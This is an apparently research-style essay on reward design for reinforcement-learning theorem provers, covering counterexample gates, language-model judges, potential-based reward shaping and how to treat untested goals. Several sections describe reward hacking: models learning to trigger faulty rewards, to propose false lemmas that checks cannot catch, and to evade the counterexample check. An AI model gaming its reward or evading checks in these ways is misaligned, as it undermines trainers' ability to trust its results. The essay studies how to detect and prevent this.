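The judge can reject lemmas that no counterexample search would catch. A second prompt instructs the judge to veto a sketch that leaves the whole difficulty in one lemma with the same conclusion as the theorem. A falsity check alone would miss this flaw whenever the theorem is true. Tsoukalas and colleagues found it in sketches that their own system ranked highly.

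A sketch with no false lemmas can still get a reward of −1, the same as a sketch with a false one. Under the prompt, each sketch gets two marks out of 10, one for its structure and one for the value of its lemmas. The overall mark is their weighted average, with 40% for structure and 60% for lemmas, multiplied by the share of lemmas that the main proof uses. A sketch with marks of 8 and 7 gets 7.4 if the main proof uses every lemma, and this presumably enters the reward formula as 0.74. If the main proof uses only four of the sketch's five lemmas, the overall mark falls to 5.9 and the reward is −1.

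Chen and colleagues write that disproving lemmas took less compute with the natural-language prover than with a theorem prover, but they give no figures. The token limits in their final search suggest why a theorem prover would need more. In that search, the Lean prover makes up to nine attempts to prove or disprove each lemma, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt, and the sketch model revises the sketch if a lemma is disproved. Using the Lean prover in training would require a search like this for every lemma of every sampled sketch. The system therefore learns from a language model's judgment during training but requires a formal disproof in its final search.

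### Wrong rejections and wrong passes

The judge's instructions contain an error that could lead it to a wrong opinion. Their list of Lean's conventions for undefined expressions gives the logarithm of every negative number as 0. Lean's library instead uses the logarithm of the number's absolute value, so log(−2) equals log 2.

```
∀ x : ℝ, Real.log (-x) = Real.log x     -- true, but the list implies it fails at x = 2
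∀ x : ℝ, x < 0 → Real.log x = 0         -- false at x = -2, but the list implies it is true
```

A judge that followed the list would reject the first lemma and pass the second. Goedel-Code-Prover should rarely reject a true lemma, because quickcheck has to produce a counterexample first. When its check is wrong, it has nearly always passed a false lemma.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed how both kinds of error affect GRPO when an answer is either right or wrong. In their analysis, the effect of training depends on the share of good answers that pass the check minus the share of bad answers that pass. Training improves the model if this difference is positive, though more slowly when it is small, and makes the model worse if it is negative. In their experiments on Python programming, with artificial errors in the reward, training switched from improving the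 model to making it worse where the theory predicts.

Seed-Prover 1.5 trains its sketch model with a different algorithm, VAPO, so the result is only a rough guide. Suppose that the judge wrongly rejects 5% of true lemmas and wrongly passes 20% of false ones, that these errors are independent, and that the sketches meet all the other conditions:

| Lemmas in the sketch | Passes if all are true | Passes if one is false | Difference |
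|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 18% | 68 points |
| 5 | 77% | 16% | 61 points |
| 10 | 60% | 13% | 47 points |

The difference stays positive, so training should still work. But a sound sketch with ten lemmas gets −1 40% of the time, compared with 14% for one with three. The model could learn to write fewer, larger lemmas, which would be harder to prove. The error rates in this example are invented because Chen and colleagues report none for their judge.

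Wrong passes are more dangerous if the model can learn to cause them. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards and concluded that the kind of error matters more than its frequency. Random errors mostly slow learning. An error that the model can learn to trigger can stop progress or ruin the model, even if it is rare at first. In one experiment they cite, a reward that wrongly accepted answers with the trigger "python" reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. In another, a judge gave too much credit to phrases that introduce reasoning, and 94% of the model's outputs became just "Thought Process:".

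Both gates could have errors of this kind. A model trained against quickcheck could learn to write lemmas that quickcheck can't evaluate, and a sketch model trained against a language model could learn to write false lemmas that look convincing. Requiring Lean to accept the sketch rules out empty answers like "Thought Process:", but not false lemmas.

A judge can also become less reliable as the model it judges improves. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that had no reference answers. It recognised 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% once they came from a stronger model. An error rate measured before training may therefore understate the errors the judge makes later. How persuasive a lemma looks does not affect whether Quickcheck can refute it, but the model can still change which lemmas it proposes.

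### How the two gates compare

| | Goedel-Code-Prover | Seed-Prover 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty of a rejection | High, because there is a counterexample to the formal lemma | A language model's opinion |
| Coverage | Lemmas that quickcheck can evaluate; others pass untested | Any lemma, with unknown accuracy |
| Cost | Up to 1,000 samples per lemma, without a model call | Written reasoning about each lemma, then about the sketch |
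| Unit of reward | One set of lemmas for one goal | One complete sketch |
| Reward | 0 if refuted, otherwise between 0 and 1 | −1 if judged invalid, otherwise +1 or −1 |

The difference in coverage matters most in pure mathematics. Chen and colleagues print a sketch for a 1999 competition problem about polynomials that are never negative. One of its lemmas states that a polynomial q that is positive everywhere is a sum of two squares. The lemma would be false if it instead stated that q is the square of a single polynomial, since x² + 1 is a counterexample. It is hard to confirm by random testing that a polynomial is positive at every real number, so a random tester would probably leave the false version untested. A language model that can do some algebra should reject it immediately.

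Neither reward identifies the lemma that caused a failure. A set with nine true lemmas and one false one gets the same reward as a set with ten false ones, so the model has to learn from many examples which lemmas to avoid. Both rewards are coarser than a score for each goal state, but scoring the set as a whole is reasonable because a single false lemma makes the proof impossible.

### The effect of the gate on training

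Neither paper includes a training run without the gate, so the gate's effect on training is unknown. For Goedel-Code-Prover, the whole reinforcement learning stage added only 1.1 to 3.2 percentage points. The gate could still have contributed more than that, because training on the ungated score might have made the model worse, as in the example with the two advantages.

The results for Seed-Prover 1.5 reflect even more changes. Its Lean prover alone solved 359 of the 660 problems in PutnamBench, and the full system solved 580. The full system also used proofs in ordinary language, repeatedly split hard lemmas and had a different compute budget.

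Training on sketches can work without a falsity check. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) kept sketches as training data if Lean accepted them with the lemmas unproved and the theorem was unchanged. The paper describes no check that the lemmas were true. With at most 32 attempts per problem, the prover solved 28.9% of PutnamBench using sketches and 10.4% without them. It might still have done better with a falsity check.

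Separating the effects would require training the same model twice, once with the gate in the reward and once without. In Goedel-Code-Prover, quickcheck also filters proposals during the final search, so researchers would have to test both trained models with that filter on and off. Otherwise the filter could hide a difference between them by removing the false lemmas that the model trained without the gate had learned to propose.

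## Deciding what refuted, surviving and untested goals should earn

Goedel-Code-Prover and Seed-Prover 1.5 reward a whole set of lemmas at once. A trainer who instead rewards single tactics, using the critic's score for each goal state, has to decide what reward to give a tactic when the check refutes the new goal, when it finds no counterexample, and when it cannot run.

### Paying for changes in the score

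Rewards for intermediate steps can teach the wrong behaviour even when each one looks sensible. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes a 1998 bicycle simulation in which the rider earned extra reward for progress toward a goal. The rider learned to circle and collect that reward repeatedly.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave a formula for extra rewards that avoids this problem:

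```
extra reward for a step  =  γ × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)
```

Φ is the potential, a number attached to each state, such as the critic's score in the case of a prover. γ is the discount factor, which the examples below set to 1 for simplicity. Ng and colleagues proved that adding this reward doesn't change which policies (rules for choosing the next action) are best. No other kind of step reward guarantees this in every environment.

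The formula works because the potentials cancel. Each step adds the potential of the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts it. Over a whole attempt, only the last potential minus the first remains, so a rider who returns to the starting point gains nothing.

### The potential at the end of an attempt

The first potential is the same for every attempt at a theorem, but the last one depends on what the prover did. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, shows that this can reverse the learner's preferences. In one example, a learner can end in a state with reward 100 and potential 10, or one with reward 0 and potential 1,000. When the potential-based reward is added, the learner prefers the state with reward 0 for any discount factor above 10/99, or about 0.1.

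The remedy is to set the potential to 0 wherever an attempt stops. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that no later step subtracts the last potential, so any other value would bias the total. Grześ notes that the rule also applies to attempts that stop after a fixed number of steps. A state where one attempt ran out of time can keep its usual potential in other attempts.

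Provers run out of budget all the time, so this rule matters for them. Suppose the critic scores "n(n + 1) is even" at 0.5. After `generalize`, it scores the false goal "m is even" at 0.8, and the prover makes no further progress before its budget runs out:

| Potential | Step to the false goal | End of the attempt | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic's score, no reset at the end | +0.3 | 0 | +0.3 |
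| Critic's score, reset to 0 at the end | +0.3 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| 0 for the refuted goal | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |

Without the reset, the prover keeps a reward of 0.3 for making the theorem impossible to prove, which can be more than an honest attempt earns. Suppose a finished proof earns 1 and has potential 0, and another route finishes the proof half the time and otherwise stops at a goal scored 0.2. That route earns 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) + 0.5 × (0.2 − 0.5) = 0.1 on average, less than the 0.3 from the false goal.

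The last two rows have the same total, but adding a gate to the reset makes the penalty arrive sooner. With the reset alone, `generalize` earns +0.3, and the penalty comes when the budget runs out, perhaps thirty tactics later. The learning algorithm then has to work out which of those tactics caused it. With the gate, the penalty falls on `generalize` itself.

### When the last potential has to stay

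With the reset, the extra rewards add up to −0.5 in every attempt, so they cancel out when GRPO compares the total rewards of whole attempts. Similarly, *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that in tasks that reward only reaching the goal, a final potential of 0 gives all attempts that miss the goal the same return. To have any effect in GRPO, the extra rewards must either count separately for each step or include the last potential.

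In *TEV*, Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) chose to keep the final potential. They trained models on long computing tasks, such as repairing a damaged database, where nearly all attempts fail at first. If a model solves a task 5% of the time, 66% of groups of eight attempts contain no success, and at a 1% solve rate, 92% contain none. With a reward for success alone, the model learns nothing from those groups. Hu and colleagues therefore add a quarter of the final potential to the reward for success.

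This changes what the model learns to aim for, but a success always earns more than a failure. Hu and colleagues calculate that the reward can favour the less successful of two policies only if their success rates differ by less than 20 percentage points.

Their potential compares the work so far with a known correct solution, which a prover doesn't have. If a critic supplies the potential instead, a false goal can earn more than a provable one. When every attempt at a theorem fails, an attempt that stops at a false goal scored 0.8 earns more than one that stops at a provable goal scored 0.6, just as the false lemma won without quickcheck. Using only a quarter of the potential doesn't help, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which shrinks by the same factor. Setting the false goal's potential to 0 reverses the order. A gate is therefore most valuable in groups without a finished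 proof, where only the potential distinguishes the attempts.

### Why the gate belongs in the potential

Giving zero reward to every step that leads to a refuted goal, while leaving the potential unchanged, breaks the cancellation. Suppose a prover can rewrite a false goal back and forth between two forms. The check refutes the first, which the critic scores at 0.2, but can't evaluate the second, which the critic scores at 0.8.

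| Step | Payment set to 0 on refutation | Potential set to 0 on refutation |
|---|---|---|
| Second form to first | 0 instead of −0.6 | −0.8 |
| First form to second | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| Round trip | +0.6 | 0 |

With the gated payment, the prover earns 0.6 for every round trip, just as the cyclist earned a reward for every circle.

A fixed penalty for refuted goals can teach the prover not to guess, even when a proof requires it. Suppose the prover has to guess a witness and is right one time in four. If a finished proof earns 1 and a refuted goal earns −1, guessing earns 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 on average, while repeating harmless simplifications until the budget runs out earns 0. With a gated potential and a reset, a wrong guess and running out the budget both earn −0.5, so guessing is the better choice because it sometimes leads to a proof.

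A refuted goal sets the potential of the whole goal state, and of the states that follow from it, to 0. Any accepted tactic applied to a false goal leaves at least one false goal, so that route can't prove the theorem, even if the check can't evaluate the new goals. The trainer can also end the attempt there, which saves compute, and the prover loses the same 0.5.

The gate sets a refuted goal's score to 0, so 0 has to be the worst value on the scale. AlphaProof's critic estimates the distance to a finished proof, and on that scale a refuted goal set to 0 would look better than any open goal. The trainer should first convert the distance into a score between 0 and 1, where 0 is the worst, as AlphaProof's search does.

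### Storing the verdict

A random test may miss a counterexample on one run and find it on the next. Suppose the test finds nothing when the prover reaches "m is even", so the step earns +0.3. If the trainer repeats the test before the next tactic and finds a counterexample, the potential of that state drops from 0.8 to 0. The trainer then never subtracts the 0.8, so the prover keeps its 0.3 even if the trainer resets the potential at the end.

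The trainer should run the counterexample check once when the prover reaches a state, store the result, and use the same potential when the prover leaves as when it arrived. According to Bahrpeyma, the potential may change during training as long as each departure uses the value from the preceding arrival. A later refutation can take effect the next time the prover reaches the state, and should then be permanent because a valid counterexample stays valid.

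Training algorithms often reuse old steps, which can cause another mismatch. If the trainer recalculates the reward for an old step, it should compute both potentials using the same version of the critic and the same set of verdicts.

The guarantee is weaker when the potential comes from a critic that learns along with the prover. Bahrpeyma warns that the best policies for the original task are then no longer guaranteed to stay the best. Freezing a copy of the critic for each round of training keeps the potential fixed within that round. Even then, the theorem doesn't cover how fast the prover learns, and a critic that overrates false goals can slow learning considerably.

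### Refuted goals

A refuted goal gets a potential of 0, which is also its correct value if only a finished proof earns a reward, because no policy can reach one from that goal. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, Klassen (2016) recommends setting each state's potential close to the best return available from that state.

The trainer should also store the refuted goal as a negative example for the critic, along with the counterexample so that someone can recheck the label later. Only the refuted goal gets the negative label, because the other goals in the state may be provable, and the goal the tactic was applied to often is. But if a later tactic replaces the refuted goal with a single new goal, that goal must also be false, so the trainer can store it as another negative example without testing it.

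The gate immediately corrects the reward for states that the check has refuted. Training the critic on the negative examples may eventually lower its scores for similar goals that the check can't evaluate.

### Surviving goals

A goal that survives the check can still be false. Suppose half of 1,000 goals are false and the check refutes 60% of the false ones. It refutes 300 and leaves 700, of which 200, or about 29%, are false. The share depends on how many goals were false to begin with:

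| False before the check | False among survivors if the check refutes 60% | If it refutes 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 1% |
| 50% | 29% | 9% |
| 80% | 62% | 29% |

If about 80% of a prover's goals are false, a check that refutes 90% of the false ones still leaves 29% of the survivors false. A surviving goal should therefore keep the critic's score without a bonus and stay unlabelled in the critic's training data.

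The trainer should also record how many samples satisfied the goal's hypotheses. If only three out of a thousand did, it is safer to treat the goal as untested.

These figures assume a fixed detection rate, but training can lower it. Each refutation reduces the prover's incentive to propose the kinds of false goal that the check recognises, while other false goals keep their full score. If half the prover's goals are still false but the check now refutes only 20% of those, 44% of the surviving goals are false.

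### Untested goals

The trainer can give untested goals the critic's full score, part of it, or nothing. The table shows what a step from a score of 0.5 to a score of 0.8 earns under each policy:

| Credit for untested goals | From a surviving goal to an untested one | Between two untested goals |
|---|---|---|
| Full | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Half | −0.1 | +0.15 |
| None | −0.5 | 0 |

Giving untested goals full credit rewards moving from goals that the check can evaluate to goals that it can't. A false claim about rational numbers scores zero once the check refutes it, but the same claim about real numbers may keep its score of 0.8. Goedel-Code-Prover's formula has this weakness.

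Giving untested goals no credit removes that incentive but penalises some good mathematics. A proof about integers may need a detour through the real numbers, and the first step of the detour would be penalised by 0.5. In abstract algebra or topology, nearly every goal may be untested. All the potentials are then 0, and the prover learns only from finished proofs. It would tend to improve most in areas where the check works.

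Reduced credit for untestable goals is a reasonable compromise. When the prover moves between untestable goals, every step reward shrinks by the same factor, so progress still earns something. The prover loses reward when it moves from a testable goal to an untestable one, but regains it if it later returns to testable goals or finishes the proof.

An audit can help the trainer choose the factor. Suppose the trainer takes 200 untested goals with an average score of 0.8 and searches at length for a proof or disproof of each. If 90 are proved, 30 are disproved and 80 remain undecided, between 45% and 85% of the goals are provable. Multiplying the scores by 0.56 would lower the average credit to about 0.45, the cautious end of that range. The trainer should repeat the audit as the prover changes, and adjust the factor only between rounds of training.

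### A reward from Lean's error messages

*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* avoids both the critic and the falsity check. In that paper, Kim and Yun train models that write a whole proof at once, and they use Lean's feedback to score each tactic:

```
every tactic in a finished proof                  1
in a failed proof, tactics before the first error    −0.05
in a failed proof, the first error and all later tactics   −0.1
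```

The method subtracts the group's average success rate from each score and, at the tactic's first token, adds the result to the normal GRPO advantage for finishing the proof. This token usually names the tactic. The table shows results for STP-Lean, a 7-billion-parameter model, with 64 attempts per theorem. ProofNet is a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics.

| Training reward | miniF2F | ProofNet |
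|---|---|---|
| No further training | 56.7% | 19.1% |
| Finished proofs only | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| Tactic scores only | 56.8% | 17.9% |
| Both | 59.2% | 19.0% |
| Both, with −0.1 for every tactic in a failed proof | 58.7% | 18.1% |

On miniF2F, adding the tactic scores to the reward for finished proofs gained 1.3 percentage points, or about three of the 244 theorems. On ProofNet, it gained 1.2 points with 32 attempts but nothing with 64. Removing the distinction between tactics with and without errors, as in the last row, lowers the results by only 0.5 and 0.9 points. Most of these differences are not much larger than the variation between evaluation runs.

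Ideally, these scores would equal the probability that all the remaining tactics are free of errors. If three tactics remain and each has an 80% chance of succeeding, the value is 0.51. It rises to 0.64, 0.8 and 1 as Lean accepts each tactic. This calculation assumes that accepting one tactic doesn't change the chances of the later ones, which is false when a tactic turns a provable goal into an unprovable one.

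If `generalize` turned 2 + 3 = 5 into 2 + x = 5, it would get −0.05 under the actual reward, and the tactic that Lean later rejects would get −0.1. A falsity check would fit easily into this scheme, because the trainer could treat `generalize` as the first error if the check refuted the new goal. The existing distinction has only a small effect, which is a reason not to expect much from the change, but nobody seems to have tried it.

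Kim and Yun also show that their scores can be written as differences in a potential. But they construct that potential backwards from the scores of a particular proof, so it depends on the whole proof instead of the state. They therefore do not claim that their reward preserves the best policies.

Their scoring of timeouts shows the problem with untested goals. A proof that takes Lean more than 15 seconds to check gets 0 for every tactic, slightly more than a proof that Lean checks and rejects. In principle, a model could therefore learn to write proofs that are slow to check. The difference in score is small, and the average proof length stayed stable, so the model probably didn't exploit it.

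### The case against gating

The first objection is that checking the states would take too much computing time. Training on 10,000 theorems with four attempts each, as Kim and Yun did, would produce about 800,000 states if each attempt had 20 tactics. At one second per state, checking them would take 222 hours on one processor core, or about three and a half hours on 64 cores. That is manageable next to a training run of 21 to 23 hours on four GPUs. At 45 seconds per state, the time limit for the solvers in the TLA+ prover, the check would take 10,000 core-hours, or more than six days on 64 cores.

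The benefit of a gate is also uncertain. The seL4 prover's counterexample filter removed false states but did not directly raise the prover's success rate. A gate could help more because it affects training as well as search, but no published comparison isolates its effect.

Wrong verdicts are another risk if the check is a language model's opinion. Suppose the judge rejects a provable goal whose potential should be 0.8. With a gated potential, the step to that goal earns −0.5 instead of +0.3, and the next step earns back the missing 0.8 if it leads to a goal the judge accepts. The total for the attempt is still correct, but the learning signal is noisier. The damage is much worse if the verdict also ends the attempt or is applied to all later states, because the prover then never gets to finish the proof. Only a counterexample or disproof checked by the proof assistant should have those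 effects.

The simplest alternative is to use the critic only to order the search and to reward only finished proofs. A false goal with a high score then only wastes search time, so no gate is necessary, and a sound proof checker ensures that only valid proofs earn a reward. However, the prover learns nothing from groups of attempts that all fail, which are common on hard theorems. Trainers can reduce this problem by starting with easier theorems.

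A trainer who chooses this option can still run the check on a sample of goals and use the refuted ones to train the critic. The sample can be as small as the budget requires, since the prover's reward doesn't depend on it.

### Running the cheapest checks first

Most states don't need a slow check, so the steps below run in order and stop as soon as one gives a definite answer. The time limits are suggested starting points, which a trainer should adjust after measuring how many false goals each step finds.

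| Step | Time limit | Goals |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up a stored verdict for the state or an earlier state on its route | Negligible | All |
| 2. Try a quick automatic proof, such as `omega` or `simp` | 0.5 seconds | All |
| 3. Test small values, then random ones | 1 second | Those that Lean can evaluate |
| 4. Run `decide` or `bv_decide` | 5 seconds | Finite ranges and machine words |
| 5. Try to prove the negation | Several minutes | Those with high scores that several proof attempts have failed to prove |

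A quick proof attempt comes early because a proved goal needs no further testing. In Isabelle, Nitpick could follow the random tests. The first four steps are fast enough to run while the prover is training. The fifth can run between rounds, and its results apply from the next round on.

If a check runs out of time, the goal counts as untested, even if no counterexample has been found so far. Time limits that are too short therefore leave many goals untested, and these are the hardest to reward well. Kim and Yun saw a similar effect when they varied the time Lean had to check a whole proof. A five-second limit gave the worst results, because even fairly simple proofs often took longer.

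### Signs that training is rewarding false goals

The clearest warning is a shaping reward that keeps rising while the number of finished proofs stays flat. The trainer should log the two separately, because their sum can hide the problem. The critic's score for the last state of each failed attempt is also worth plotting. If that score rises over time without more finished proofs, the prover may be learning to reach goals that the critic overrates.

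Longer attempts are another sign. Hu and colleagues tested a version of their reward that rewarded the model with the potential after every step, instead of the change in potential. The model then produced longer attempts and more often ran out of space before submitting its work, because it could collect the same reward repeatedly by staying in a high-potential state. A prover with this fault might keep rewriting a false goal until its budget ran out.

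Changes in which tactics the prover uses can show how it is earning the reward. A sudden increase in `exfalso`, `clear`, `generalize` without an equation, or `have` without a proof is suspicious if the attempts that use them rarely succeed. A growing share of untested goals is also suspicious, especially if the theorems haven't changed.

The share of refuted goals can fall because the prover produces fewer false goals or because the check misses more of them. If half of all goals are false and the check refutes 60% of those, it refutes 30% of all goals. If the prover learns to produce false goals that are harder to refute, and the check refutes only 20% of them, the share falls to 10%, though half of all goals are still false. To tell the two cases apart, the trainer can take a random sample of surviving and untested goals in each round and spend several minutes trying to disprove each one.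 If the share of disproved goals in the sample rises while the ordinary check refutes fewer, the prover is probably learning to avoid the check.
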